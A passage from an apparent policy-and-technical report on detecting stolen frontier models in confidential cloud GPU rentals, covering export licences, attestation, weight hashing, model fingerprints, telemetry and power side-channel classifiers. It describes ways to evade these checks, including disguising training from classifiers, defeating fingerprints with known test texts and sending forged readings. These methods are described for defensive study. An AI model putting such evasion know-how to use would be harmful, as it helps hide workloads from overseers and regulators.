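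The November rule gives BIS more opportunities of this kind by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher risk of diversion. Because this requirement depends on the destination rather than on how much computing power a tenant receives, BIS could use the licences to set conditions for confidential rentals far below 12,000,000 TPP, such as identifying the customer's real owners. This would fit the scenario better than lowering the threshold worldwide.

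The five-country requirement has a large exclusion. Companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States need no licence for chips they receive in the five countries, if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Google rents out confidential GPUs in Singapore and Indonesia and would presumably qualify. The exclusion does not cover the separate control on large volumes of computing power for customers from listed countries.

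The rule requires due diligence from chip exporters as well as data centres, so NVIDIA also has reason to ask about tenants. A provider that wants to buy more GPUs should expect questions about its customers. NVIDIA can also refuse a sale that the law would allow, or set stricter terms. NVIDIA's leverage is greatest before delivery, because a provider that already has its GPUs has less to lose by ignoring the company, unless it needs more.

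### Proposals in Washington and rules in host countries

Two US proposals would address rentals more directly. One, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House of Representatives in January 2026. It would give BIS explicit authority over remote access to controlled technology, so the agency would not have to regulate rentals through the movement of chips. It might also help close the gap for servers that never leave the United States.

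BIS made the other proposal in January 2024. It would require US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, including small ones, and to report when those customers train a large AI model that could assist malicious cyber activity. The reporting duty relates more directly to the model itself than § 744.24 does, but it concerns training, so a state with a stolen model that is already trained might never trigger a report.

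Countries that host data centres can set their own requirements. Malaysia announced in July 2025 that companies need a permit to export, tranship or transit high-performance AI chips of US origin. The permit rule helps to stop smuggling, but it doesn't cover a tenant who uses a chip remotely, because the chip doesn't move. In Singapore, prosecutors charged three men with fraud in 2025, alleging that they lied to server suppliers about who would end up with the equipment. Fraud law could conceivably also apply to a tenant who lies about its identity or purpose, even where the host country has no special rule for AI.

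A host country could also make customer checks a condition of a data centre's operating licence. Compute Forecast's opinion article *Singapore’s AI Data Center Standard* presents Singapore's licensing of AI data centres as a template for computing permits elsewhere. Such a permit could cover every provider in the country, including US companies that the five-country requirement excludes.

Host governments now have a stronger incentive to stop evasion of the November rule. BIS says it will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the US export control system. A government that depends on American chips for its data centres might prefer checking tenants' identities to risking these penalties.

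## Making the tenant prove what it runs

Customer checks establish who is renting, but not what the machines are doing. Only the tenant can show that without breaking the protection, and it already has a tool for doing so, called attestation. A provider or regulator could ask for the signed reports the tenant uses to check the machine, but these would currently reveal very little about the model.

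### What a valid report leaves out

The launch measurement covers the general-purpose program that serves the model, but not the weights, which are loaded later. If two tenants rent identical machines and start the same open-source serving program with the same settings, their launch measurements will be identical, even if one then loads a model anybody can download and the other loads a stolen one.

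This separation is useful because, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain, the program's image is normally unencrypted, so anyone who obtained it could extract a secret built into it.

An Intel TDX report also has a field that software inside the virtual machine can fill, and the signature covers both this field and the launch measurement. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses the field to report hashes of models and data. But the tenant normally chooses the program, and a dishonest tenant could write one that reports the hash of a harmless model instead of the one it runs. The field is useful only if the verifier recognises the program and knows that it fills in the field accurately.

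### A second verifier

The smallest change would be to send the tenant's attestation reports to the provider or a regulator as well. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a service that could be adapted for this. It runs in its own TEE and holds a policy written by the user. When a confidential virtual machine starts, it sends reports on itself and its GPUs to the service, which releases decryption keys only if the reports satisfy the policy. A provider could run a similar service with its own policy. It could keep the machine off the network until the reports passed, though it would not hold the key to the tenant's weights.

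An honest tenant gives up almost no privacy by doing this. The provider learns that the hardware is genuine, which firmware it has, and the hash of the software loaded at startup. If the tenant built its own image, the provider has probably never seen that hash and can't tell what software it represents.

A state could also extract a signing key from a server it owns, as TEE.fail demonstrated, and use it to sign false reports. The provider can guard against this because it knows which processor it has rented out and can compare the identifier in the report with its own records. A remote regulator would need those records from the provider to make the same check.

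### Only approved software

An unfamiliar hash becomes informative if the provider admits only images from a published list. Somebody then has to confirm that each approved image matches the source code that auditors read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three ways to do this. Several parties can build the program independently and compare the results, specialists can analyse the finished program, or everyone can adopt a version that a third party has built and vouched for. They aimed to protect weights and user data, but the same checks would also serve an overseer.

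An approved image must also prevent the tenant from installing other software later. Attestation describes the start of a session, so a tenant with login access could pass the check and then replace the serving program. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) reports on a working service that largely prevents this. Its attestation covers the virtual machine's image, the containers (packaged programs) that may run on it, their startup commands and the storage they may attach.

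Some honest tenants would find this restrictive. A company with its own inference software would have to show it to an auditor and wait for approval of each update. The delay could be expensive, since serving software may need changes before it runs efficiently in confidential mode.

The approved program would also have to withstand attacks from the tenant, who may be hostile and who supplies the weights file and every prompt. Engineers mostly harden these programs against the host. A bug in how the program reads the weights file could let the tenant take control of it after attestation. Even without a bug, an approved loader can run a stolen model, so the list of approved programs has to be combined with evidence about the weights.

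### Hashing the weights

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* describes a service whose container image contains the expected hashes of the model's files. The weights arrive separately, and a startup program checks them against those hashes before the serving program can load them. The launch measurement therefore identifies the model, but each new model needs a new image.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) keeps the program general. Software in the TEE hashes the weights once at startup and signs the hash with a key created inside the TEE. The hardware attests to that key once, so it doesn't have to produce a slow report for every answer. The paper mentions a regulator as one possible verifier.

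Nobody can reconstruct a model from its hash. If the hash matches that of a known model, the verifier learns which model the tenant is running. Otherwise it learns only whether two rentals use the same file. A tenant might reasonably object to revealing even this much, since several large cloud companies sell their own AI services and would learn which competing models their customers use.

Hashing a model doesn't take long enough to matter. Chantasantitam and colleagues took about 27 seconds to hash a 15 GB model. At that rate, hashing a model with one trillion one-byte weights would take about half an hour at each start, and software that hashed several parts of the file at once would be faster.

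An exact hash lets an honest tenant prove that it runs an unmodified open-weight model, and the overseer can then stop asking. Exact hashes are poor at catching tenants running stolen models, though, because changing one weight produces a completely different hash.

### PAL\*M

PAL\*M, which researchers at the University of Waterloo and KTH released in January 2026, can also provide evidence of where a model came from. It attests a property of an AI operation, for example that a certain model produced a certain answer, without showing the verifier the model or the data. The working version uses an Intel TDX virtual machine and one H100 GPU:

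1. Someone requests an operation and supplies a challenge, along with any inputs.
2. PAL\*M's program copies the inputs into protected memory and hashes what it actually uses, so the host cannot swap them unnoticed.
3. The program runs the operation, hashes the outputs and collects the GPU's attestation evidence.
4. It puts the operation, the challenge and the hashes into the free field of the TDX report. The processor authenticates the report, and a small protected program from Intel signs it.
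5. The verifier checks the signature, the measurement of PAL\*M's own program and the GPU evidence. It then asks an authority that it trusts whether the hashes belong to known models or datasets.

Chantasantitam and colleagues define ten kinds of proof. Three concern datasets: how somebody processed one, how some attribute is distributed in it, and whether two different hashes belong to it. Five concern models, covering training, optimisation in general, fine-tuning, quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits) and evaluation on a test. The remaining two cover a single answer and a whole chat session. For a single answer, the evidence consists of

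h(question), h(model), h(tokenizer), h(answer), GPU evidence

where h is an ordinary cryptographic hash and the tokenizer is the component that splits text into tokens.

Training data needs a different kind of hash, because training programs often read a huge dataset from disk in random order. PAL\*M hashes each record together with its position and multiplies the results in a finite number system:

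dataset hash = h(record 1, position 1) × h(record 2, position 2) × …

Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so random reading doesn't change the hash, but a replaced or repositioned record does.

The tests used GPT-2 for training and three models with about 4 to 8 billion weights for most other operations.

| Operation | Extra time, as a share of the total |
|---|---|
| Processing or describing a dataset | 0.02–42.5% |
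| Training | 0.01–5.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.1–2.3% |
| Quantization | 4.8% |
| Evaluation | 0.1–11.2% |
| Chat session of 50 prompts | 3.8–11.4% |
| Single prompt | 46–66% |

The high figures for datasets and evaluation come from runs that hashed records one by one from disk. These percentages are shares of the total time, so the largest ones understate the slowdown. The single-prompt test on Llama-3.1-8B took 14.5 seconds without PAL\*M and 43.3 seconds with it, about three times as long. Nearly all the extra time went into hashing the weights. A server that did this once and then ran for weeks would hardly slow down, though the figures don't include the ordinary slowdown from confidential mode.

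The researchers also modelled the protocol in the Tamarin Prover, a program that searches for possible attacks. They used it to confirm that a verifier accepts evidence only if the measured program ran the stated operation on the stated inputs. That result assumes that the Intel and NVIDIA hardware works as promised. The proof excludes side channels, devices on the memory bus and physically swapped GPUs, so it doesn't cover an attack like TEE.fail.

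Size is a more immediate limit, because PAL\*M assumes that the weights fit into the memory of one GPU, which was 94 GB in the test machine. It leaves proofs of training across several machines for later. The largest model tested had less than a hundredth as many weights as the one-trillion-weight example. PAL\*M also proves only what its own program did and doesn't cover the tenant's other machines, so a provider would have to require evidence from every machine in the rental.

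Still, property proofs could spare many honest tenants a more intrusive check. PAL\*M's developers can add a property by writing another measuring script, and a useful script might show that a model has fewer than, say, 20 billion weights. A tenant with a small private model could show it isn't running a frontier model without revealing anything else. With a suitable script, a retailer claiming the recommender exemption might be able to prove what kind of program it runs.

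Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a claim mathematically, could in principle do the same without relying on a TEE. But Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a figure of about 15 minutes for verifying one training step of VGG11, an old image-recognition network. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) also identifies speed as the obstacle for large models. It said that TEEs might be able to attest the exact program and model, but that the necessary firmware was lacking. PAL\*M has since shown that existing hardware can do this on a small scale.

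### From 16 bits to 8

Suppose a developer stores a model's trillion weights at 16 bits each in a 2,000 GB file, and registers the file's hash with cloud providers in case somebody steals the model. A thief copies the file and converts the weights to 8 bits each, which halves the file to 1,000 GB and lets it fit on one server with eight B200 GPUs. Honest operators also convert models this way to save money.

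If a thief converts a stolen model's weights to 8-bit numbers, the file changes but the model still works almost as well. In a group of weights whose largest absolute value is 1.27, an 8-bit number can represent whole steps from −127 to 127, so each step is worth 0.01. A weight of 0.4237 is stored as 42 steps, which converts back to 0.42. No weight in the group moves by more than half a step, or 0.005, and the model's answers usually change very little. But the file's hash no longer matches the registered one, so a provider that checks only that hash would let the thief run the model.

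An honest tenant can repair the broken link. PAL\*M's proof of quantization includes the hashes of both the original and the quantized model, so a tenant can show that its 8-bit file came from a well-known open-weight model. A thief has no such original to point to, but neither does a company that trained its own private model, so a missing link isn't evidence of theft.

To recognise the stolen model itself, an overseer needs a fingerprint, meaning a measurement that stays nearly the same when somebody modifies the weights. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, propose one called TrFP. A language model processes text in layers, each of which updates a list of numbers called the hidden state. TrFP runs 200 test texts through the model. For each text and layer, it records the relative size of the update,

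relative update = size of the change ÷ size of the state before the change

as well as how this ratio differs from the previous layer's and how far the state has moved from its starting point. It then compares these records for two models and calculates a similarity score of at most 1. A score of 0.5 or more counts as a match.

Tang and colleagues tested TrFP and five earlier methods on 56 models from seven families, with 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. (PCS cannot compare quantized models, so it had somewhat fewer.)

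| Method | What it compares | Related pairs recognised | Unrelated pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights directly | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | Hidden states | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | Responses to chosen concepts | 100% | 2.1% |
| AttnDiff | Attention patterns | 100% | 28.6% |
| TrFP | Changes from layer to layer | 100% | 100% |

At this threshold, REEF would flag every tenant for copying. Models trained separately on similar text end up with similar hidden states, so similarity alone is weak evidence of copying. After quantization with GPTQ, a common method, the three models tested still had TrFP scores of 0.92, 0.89 and 0.83 against their originals, while the ICS score for one of them fell to 0.007. TrFP could still identify models after fine-tuning, merging and the removal of parts of the network.

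TrFP's perfect result included no false alarms among 672 unrelated pairs, but even if those pairs were independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.4%. At that rate, checking 10,000 honest tenants would produce about 40 false alarms for each model on the list. The true rate could be higher, because the pairs come from only seven families and are far from independent. The models tested were also small, with at most about 14 billion weights. A match would justify asking the tenant for an explanation but not cutting it off, since the tenant might, for instance, have a licence for the model.

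The test texts must stay secret. When Tang and colleagues let an attacker optimise a model against known texts, the score on those texts fell towards −1. The score on the owner's private texts stayed above 0.5 throughout the attack, although the researchers say stronger attacks need further study.

TrFP needs access to the model's internal states, while some other fingerprints work from its answers. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports false-positive rates at or near zero and high detection rates after quantization and further training. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), the developer inserts the fingerprint into the model beforehand, and it mostly survives both kinds of change. Answer-based methods would suit an investigator who can query a suspicious service. They don't help if only the operator's staff can query it, as is presumably the case for a small intelligence operation.

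### An auditor inside the TEE

An audit program inside the TEE could read those internal states without showing them to the provider. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running audits this way to keep both the model and the test data from leaking, and acknowledges that everyone then depends on the hardware makers. To look for stolen models, the audit program could receive each developer's fingerprint and test texts encrypted, as it does the tenant's weights. It would run the texts through the loaded model, compare the results with the fingerprint and send out only "match" or "no match". The serving program would have to refuse any weights the audit program had not examined, or the tenant could swap models after the check.

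In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest limiting the result of a confidential check to a few bits so that it cannot leak much. This matters to honest tenants, who would be letting somebody else's program examine their most valuable file. They would also want assurance that the provider won't later extend the check to their prompts. The service in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* could help, because it declares each report to the user before sending it to the provider. In a test, the report matched the signed declaration exactly. A suspect would see the declaration too, which is acceptable for routine audits but awkward in a secret investigation.

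A list of fingerprints from known thefts would probably be short, because a developer might not know that its model has been stolen, or might not want to admit it. It would work better if developers registered the fingerprint of every frontier model in advance. The fingerprints are tiny. TrFP's fingerprint for Kimi K2, a model with about one trillion weights, takes up 0.14 megabytes and doesn't contain the weights.

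Developers would still have three reasons to hesitate:

- A fingerprint has an entry for every layer, so it reveals how many layers the model has.
- Large cloud companies are often competitors of the developers whose fingerprints they would hold.
- A provider that physically attacked its own TEE might extract the test texts, and a thief who obtained them could train the model to avoid a match.

Encrypted delivery deals with most of the first two concerns, and a neutral body could hold the register. The third is less serious than it looks because a developer can replace compromised texts. Tang and colleagues got clear separation with five different kinds of text, and 100 to 200 texts were enough for stable results, so developers could give each provider a different set. The register would also need dated entries and some proof of ownership, because a dishonest company could otherwise register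 a rival's model as its own and have the rival's customers flagged.

Frontier developers would probably share fingerprints on these terms, since they have the most to gain. But no such register appears to exist for their models, and nobody has published a working version of the whole arrangement on a server large enough to run a frontier model.

### Confidential mode for vetted customers

A provider could avoid most of this engineering by offering large confidential rentals only to customers it has investigated. The provider would learn who owns each customer and why the customer wants the machines, but nothing about the workload. Honest tenants would give up some anonymity and time, and new companies without a track record might have trouble qualifying.

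The rule need not cover every customer. Even at half a byte per weight, a one-trillion-weight model takes up 500 GB, whereas a single B200 has 192 GB of memory. A provider could exempt customers who rent one confidential GPU and start vetting at three or four. It would have to count the GPUs across all of a customer's machines, since a model can be split over several.

Vetting fails if a state uses a convincing front company, takes over a real customer's account or rents through a reseller. These weaknesses are serious against an intelligence service, but less so if the provider combines vetting with technical evidence. For example, the provider could let customers choose between an investigation of their ownership and proof that they run an approved model. A hospital running a well-known open model could then give the proof and skip most of the paperwork.

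### Usage reports from the chip

The chip could also sign a record of its work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses verifiable reports of how much computing a training project used, how its chips were connected and where they were. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explores designs with a separate "guarantee processor" and a secure enclosure.

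Baker and colleagues describe a more informative version called workload certificates. When a tenant loads a program, it declares whether the program trains or runs a model and where the weights will be in memory. Trusted system software checks the declaration and signs a certificate. The check is difficult because a tenant could disguise weights as something else, and they list verifying the code and the model's location despite such tricks as an open research problem. Dishonest chips mixed in with honest ones could also exchange data without recording it.

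They have a neater way to catch tenants who hide certificates. Each certificate states how many GPU-hours it covers, and the total must equal the GPU-hours the chips were available. A cloud provider could easily check this because it already knows how many GPU-hours it has rented out. It could demand PAL\*M-style evidence for all of them and so find any machine the tenant had left out.

Usage totals alone would do little against small-scale secret use, because a few servers can perform as many operations running a stolen model as running a legal one. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to thousands of chips running for months, so that verification doesn't intrude on smaller users. They also warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

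### How ready the hardware is

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) is the most systematic assessment and rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms are production systems or functional prototypes. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research, mechanisms that "require R&D" lack a working prototype, and "speculative" mechanisms are only concepts.

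| Mechanism | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Refusing or limiting cloud access | Currently deployable |
| Identity checks on customers | Near-term |
| Remote attestation with commercial TEEs | Near-term |
| Remote attestation that resists state attackers | Requires R&D |
| Proving properties of a workload in a TEE | Requires R&D |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Claims certified by a guarantee processor | Requires R&D |

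The rating for workload proofs looks too pessimistic for running models, as opposed to training them. By Ansari's definitions, PAL\*M's working prototype should raise the rating by at least one level for models that fit on one GPU. Ansari also names the lack of multi-GPU support as the central limitation, but Asad and Grunseid have since tested eight GPUs in one confidential machine. Nobody has yet shown workload proofs for a frontier-sized model on such a machine.

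The rating for counting operations seems about right. The H100 already has suitable performance counters, but they are meant for debugging and not designed to resist tampering, and full confidential mode switches them off. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, then another four years to deploy them widely. A regulator that wants results before 2030 should therefore not count on new chips.

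Ansari considers three levels of attacker: commercial companies, well-resourced groups and states. Against states, the aim is to make tampering leave evidence that inspectors can find, rather than to prevent it. That standard makes sense for a treaty under which a state holds its own chips. In a rental, the provider has physical access to the chips and the suspect state does not, so these designs should be harder to defeat than the ratings suggest, unless the provider is helping the tenant.

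A provider could introduce vetting and a list of approved images first, then require weight hashes from tenants that run known models. Fingerprint audits would catch more, but they need a register and a trial on a large server.

| Design | What the verifier learns | What an honest tenant gives up | Who must be trusted | Main way it fails | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second verifier | Genuine hardware, firmware version, hash of the starting software | Almost nothing | Chip makers | Nobody recognises the hash | The parts exist |
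| Approved images only | Which program is running | Custom software and quick updates | Chip makers, code auditors | An approved loader runs a stolen model | Yes, in individual services |
| Weight hashes | Exact identity of a listed model | Privacy about its choice of model | Chip makers, code auditors | Any change to the weights | Yes, in individual services |
| Property proofs | One chosen fact, such as the model's origin | Some speed and flexibility | Chip makers, whoever supplies reference values | Machines left outside the proof | Prototype on one GPU |
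| Fingerprint audit | Whether the model matches a registered one | Letting an outside program test its weights | Chip makers, auditor, keeper of the register | False matches, leaked test texts, unregistered models | Fingerprints and audit designs exist, but not the whole system |
| Vetted customers only | Who the customer is | Anonymity and time | The provider's investigators | Front companies and hijacked accounts | Providers could start now |
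| Signed usage reports | How much computing took place | Privacy about its usage | Chip makers | Stolen and legal models use similar amounts | No, probably years away |

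## What the provider can still learn from power, traffic and usage

Confidential mode hides the model, but the provider still knows how many GPUs the tenant has and for how long, and it can measure their power use and network traffic without the tenant's cooperation. Researchers can usually tell from readings like these whether a GPU is training a model, and sometimes roughly how large the model is. There is no good way to tell from these readings whether a model is stolen or is an open-weight model of the same size and design.

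### Which readings the provider keeps

Suppose a tenant rents one server with eight B200s and runs a model with one trillion one-byte weights. The provider knows from its records that the server has 1,536 GB of GPU memory, which limits the size of any model held there. If the weights arrive over the network, the provider also sees about 1,000 GB of encrypted data come in at the start.

After that, traffic may be very light. MiniMax-M2.7 reached 5,717 tokens per second on such a server in confidential mode, a rate that produces about 26 kilobytes of text per second, or 2.2 GB a day, before network overhead. A server that draws a lot of power all day and sends out this little data is probably not streaming video, but the provider may not be able to tell whether it is generating text or running a scientific simulation.

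The provider can also see when traffic rises and falls and which network addresses it goes to. Measuring a server's heat reveals little beyond what its power use already shows, because nearly all the electricity it uses ends up as heat.

The GPU's own readings are harder for the provider to get. Software normally collects them through the NVIDIA driver. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that when a provider assigns a whole GPU to a virtual machine, only the driver inside that virtual machine has access to the GPU. Readings such as utilisation and memory use therefore reach the tenant, not the provider. The same is true when a tenant rents a whole GPU in this way without confidential computing.

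The provider can also take readings through the management controller, a small second computer on the server's motherboard. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* lists temperature, power and cooling sensors among the things an operator can read this way on a DGX B200, NVIDIA's eight-GPU server. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* describes power management software that uses the controller to collect power readings and to set limits for individual GPUs.

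It is unclear how much of this is still available in confidential mode. The controller gets only anonymous information about the card's health, and Nertney and Mandakolathur don't list which readings that includes. Temperature presumably counts as health information, and power might. A provider can find out by switching one of its own GPUs to confidential mode and querying the controller. It should also get NVIDIA's answer in writing, since a firmware update could change what the GPU reports.

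| Reading | Who can take it during a confidential session |
|---|---|
| Number of GPUs and hours of use | Provider |
| Power draw of the server or rack | Provider |
| Network volume, timing and addresses | Provider |
| Timing of transfers between CPU and GPU | Provider, in part, by watching shared memory |
| Power and temperature of each GPU, through the management controller | Unclear from NVIDIA's documents |
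| GPU utilisation, memory use and clock speeds, through the driver | Tenant |
| Detailed performance counters | Nobody, in full confidential mode |

The shared memory in the fourth row also carries the partly readable commands that Gu and colleagues examined, so a provider could combine the timing of those commands with its power readings.

A server-wide power meter is most informative when one tenant has the whole server. If several tenants share it, the provider sees only their combined power draw and has to work out how much each one used.

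### The proposal to classify workloads

The idea that providers should use such readings for oversight comes from *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). It proposes that cloud companies act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as banks do when they check customers for money laundering. Providers would keep records, verify what customers tell them, help protect models from theft and, in some cases, cut off customers who break the rules.

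Heim and colleagues argued that information providers mostly already have could reveal a workload's type, such as large-scale training or inference, and how much computing it has used. They thought providers could not verify more detailed properties, such as the kind of training data, without access to the customer's code and data. They also listed resistance to evasion as an unsolved problem.

The proposal focused on customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Knowing what type of work these customers run and how much computing they use helps a regulator a lot, because the rules under discussion in 2024 applied to large training runs. A small intelligence operation with a finished model would use far less computing and wouldn't need to train anything.

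### The telemetry study of June 2026

The paper offered little evidence on how well classification would work against somebody trying to defeat it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested this on a fairly large scale. They took nine readings per second from NVIDIA's standard monitoring software:

- how busy the GPU's processor and its memory were (two readings)
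- how much memory was in use
- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory
- the amount of data going to and from the GPU over PCIe

None of these shows the weights, the training data or the text that a user types. Collecting them does not measurably slow the GPU.

The study covered 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 trained a model, 352 ran a finished model, and 185 did other work such as simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. The classifier divided the readings into short windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculated 166 statistics for each. It then passed them to a random forest of 400 decision trees, which vote on the answer.

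Training leaves a recognisable pattern because it involves more steps than inference. The model first processes the data, as it would in inference. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the first step, and updates the weights. This cycle repeats until training ends.

Readings from a single moment would not be enough to recognise training. In a separate check of 286 ways to run AI models without training them, Rahman and Tajdari found that 101 had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in the range typical of training. The classifier therefore relies heavily on how the readings change over time.

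The classifier told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. Shortening the window to five seconds made almost no difference. The classifier was also more than 99% accurate on each of nine GPU models when the researchers trained it only on the other eight.

The researchers then spent five rounds disguising training as something else and improving the classifier in response. They tried 20 families of disguise, which account for 421 of the training runs.

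| What the classifier faced | Training detected |
|---|---|
| A disguise it had learned from | 100% |
| An unfamiliar disguise, by an adversary who did not know the classifier | 59–100%, depending on the disguise; 95.2% on average |
| An unfamiliar disguise spread over several GPUs | At least 99.6% |
| An unfamiliar disguise, by an adversary who knew the classifier | 43–87% |

These figures are for a classifier that had already been trained on other disguises. A version trained only on ordinary work missed some disguised runs entirely. Adversaries who could inspect the fourth-round classifier evaded it up to 94% of the time, until the researchers retrained it. A provider that never updated its classifier would therefore have much weaker protection than the 98.2% suggests, and would also have to keep the classifier's details secret.

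The results for several GPUs are more encouraging, because training on many GPUs requires constant communication that is hard to disguise. But Rahman and Tajdari tested at most eight GPUs in one server, and they did not test a service that answers many users at once, which is a common and legitimate use of a rented server.

### Readings from inside a confidential machine

All these results depend on the readings being genuine. Rahman and Tajdari say that a real monitoring system would need a tamper-proof way to read the GPU, signed data that nobody can replace with an old recording, and proof that the monitoring software is unchanged.

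The threat model for a cloud tenant assumes that the adversary controls its own programs but not the hypervisor or hardware. That assumption fails in a confidential rental because the driver that supplies the nine readings runs inside the tenant's virtual machine. The provider can't inspect that machine, so a dishonest tenant could send the provider invented numbers. To prevent this, the provider would have to require an approved image with a monitoring program that the tenant cannot alter, and it could then ask for evidence about the weights as well.

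Rahman and Tajdari do not report testing the classifier in confidential mode. The basic difference between training and inference should remain, since confidential mode does not change the arithmetic. But it makes the GPU wait longer for each piece of work from the CPU, which could alter the patterns the classifier relies on. A provider should at least retrain and test a classifier on its own confidential machines before using it on customers.

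The provider can check some GPU readings against the electricity supply. On a desktop computer, the researchers compared the GPU's reported power with a smart plug's measurements at the wall during 49 workloads. The two tracked each other closely for ordinary work. The wall measurement was 68–80 watts higher than the GPU's reading for ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180–230 watts higher for some disguised runs, because the disguise kept the CPU busy. A server-level meter could expose some false readings in the same way, although its measurements would be harder to interpret with eight GPUs running at once.

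### Measuring from outside

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, took measurements without relying on the tenant's software. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and recorded ten million samples per second for five seconds at a time. An operator can mislead the observer only by interfering with the probe or changing the computation.

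One study made 930 power recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Its classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. Accuracy was still about 95% when the sampling rate was reduced to 38,000 samples per second. That is far faster than an ordinary power meter samples, so the result doesn't show that a provider could do this with its existing meters.

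Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four disguises, which reduced training speed by 28–69%. For each disguise, they trained the classifier on the other three. It caught at least 99% of runs for three of the disguises and 48–88% for the fourth, which rose to at least 98% with an added rule for recognising weight updates. They compare this with 98.2%, which they describe as the average for unseen disguises in Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry study, but 98.2% is that study's overall accuracy. Its average for unseen disguises is 95.2%, or 92.2% including adversaries who knew the classifier.

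This approach should suit a confidential rental better, because the provider owns the power supply and the measurement doesn't pass through the tenant's virtual machine. There are several gaps, however:

- Gargiulo and Kulp report no test in confidential mode.
- They used a single GPU, and their models had only 4 to 21 billion weights.
- Their inference recordings covered a model reading text but not writing an answer, which is a large part of what a chatbot or coding agent does.
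- The H200 they used is a separate card with its own power cable. Large eight-GPU servers usually supply power through a circuit board, so a provider would need to attach the probe somewhere else.

None of these looks like a fundamental obstacle. A provider could find out fairly quickly whether the method still works by running known models on its own confidential servers and recording the power draw.

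### Timing puzzles

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) start from a harder case, in which the observer trusts neither the computer nor the GPU. The observer sends the GPU a puzzle that takes a predictable amount of work, then checks the answer and how long it took. If the GPU is busy with something else, the answer should arrive late.

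They ran such puzzles on a small, older GPU, the T4, that was also running a language model. A model with 1.1 billion weights delayed the answers somewhat, and one with about 7 billion delayed them more. Other puzzles use long chains of steps that the GPU cannot do in parallel, or the matrix multiplication that makes up most of an AI model's work.

Another test checks the GPU's memory. The observer stores a block of random data there and, at unpredictable moments, asks for a calculation that needs the whole block. If the tenant has moved the data elsewhere to make room, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection, so the answer takes longer.

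Monfared and colleagues describe these measurements as heuristic indicators, not proofs, and suggest that puzzles could fill gaps in what confidential mode reports. But the tenant would have to run the puzzle program inside its virtual machine. A provider could make this a condition of the rental. The puzzles would also use computing time and power the tenant is paying for.

The memory test could in principle show that a large model is not present. An eight-GPU B200 server has 1,536 GB of memory, and a trillion weights at half a byte each take 500 GB. To rule out such a model, the provider would have to fill more than 1,036 GB, about two-thirds of the memory, with random data. Few honest customers would accept that, and a provider could get nearly the same result by renting them fewer GPUs. The puzzles seem more useful for checking how busy a GPU is when the chip can't produce a signed usage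 report.

### A stolen model or an open one?

If one tenant runs Kimi K2, an open-weight model with about one trillion weights, and another runs a stolen model of the same size on identical servers, knowing the type of work and the size of the model would not be enough for the provider to tell which tenant has the stolen model.

Type of work is the best tested of these, but the least useful here. Both tenants are running finished models, so the telemetry study's classifier should correctly label both "not training", and even a perfect version could not tell the thief from the other tenant. It could detect someone training the stolen model further, but it would show only that training was taking place, which is legal for most customers.

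Classification could still expose a customer's false statement. If a customer says it uses its GPUs only to answer queries, but they appear to be training a model, the provider has a reason to ask questions. Classification would help less with the exemption for recommender systems in US export rules, because recommender systems and chatbots both run models that are already trained. Neither the telemetry study nor the power-probe study tested whether a classifier can tell the two apart.

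The model's size is easier to estimate. The number of GPUs sets an upper limit, and the initial download may give a closer figure. Power readings may help too. *Energon* (2025) reports that well-known language models had distinct power patterns on an A40, an older data-centre GPU, and that these patterns varied with model size, including the number of layers. But a frontier model may be a mixture of experts, which uses only a fraction of its weights for each token, so its power pattern might resemble that of a much smaller model.

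A good estimate of model size would let a provider rule out tenants whose models are clearly too small, but it would not distinguish between the two tenants in the example.

Outside observers have so far only been able to recognise a model from earlier recordings. *PAGE404* (2026) describes an observer that shares a machine with its target and measures delays in data transfers between CPU and GPU memory. From about eight seconds of measurements, it could identify with nearly 94% accuracy which of a set of known GPU programs was running. In another test, a classifier trained to recognise language models on one cloud's machines picked the right model 72% of the time on another cloud's machines.

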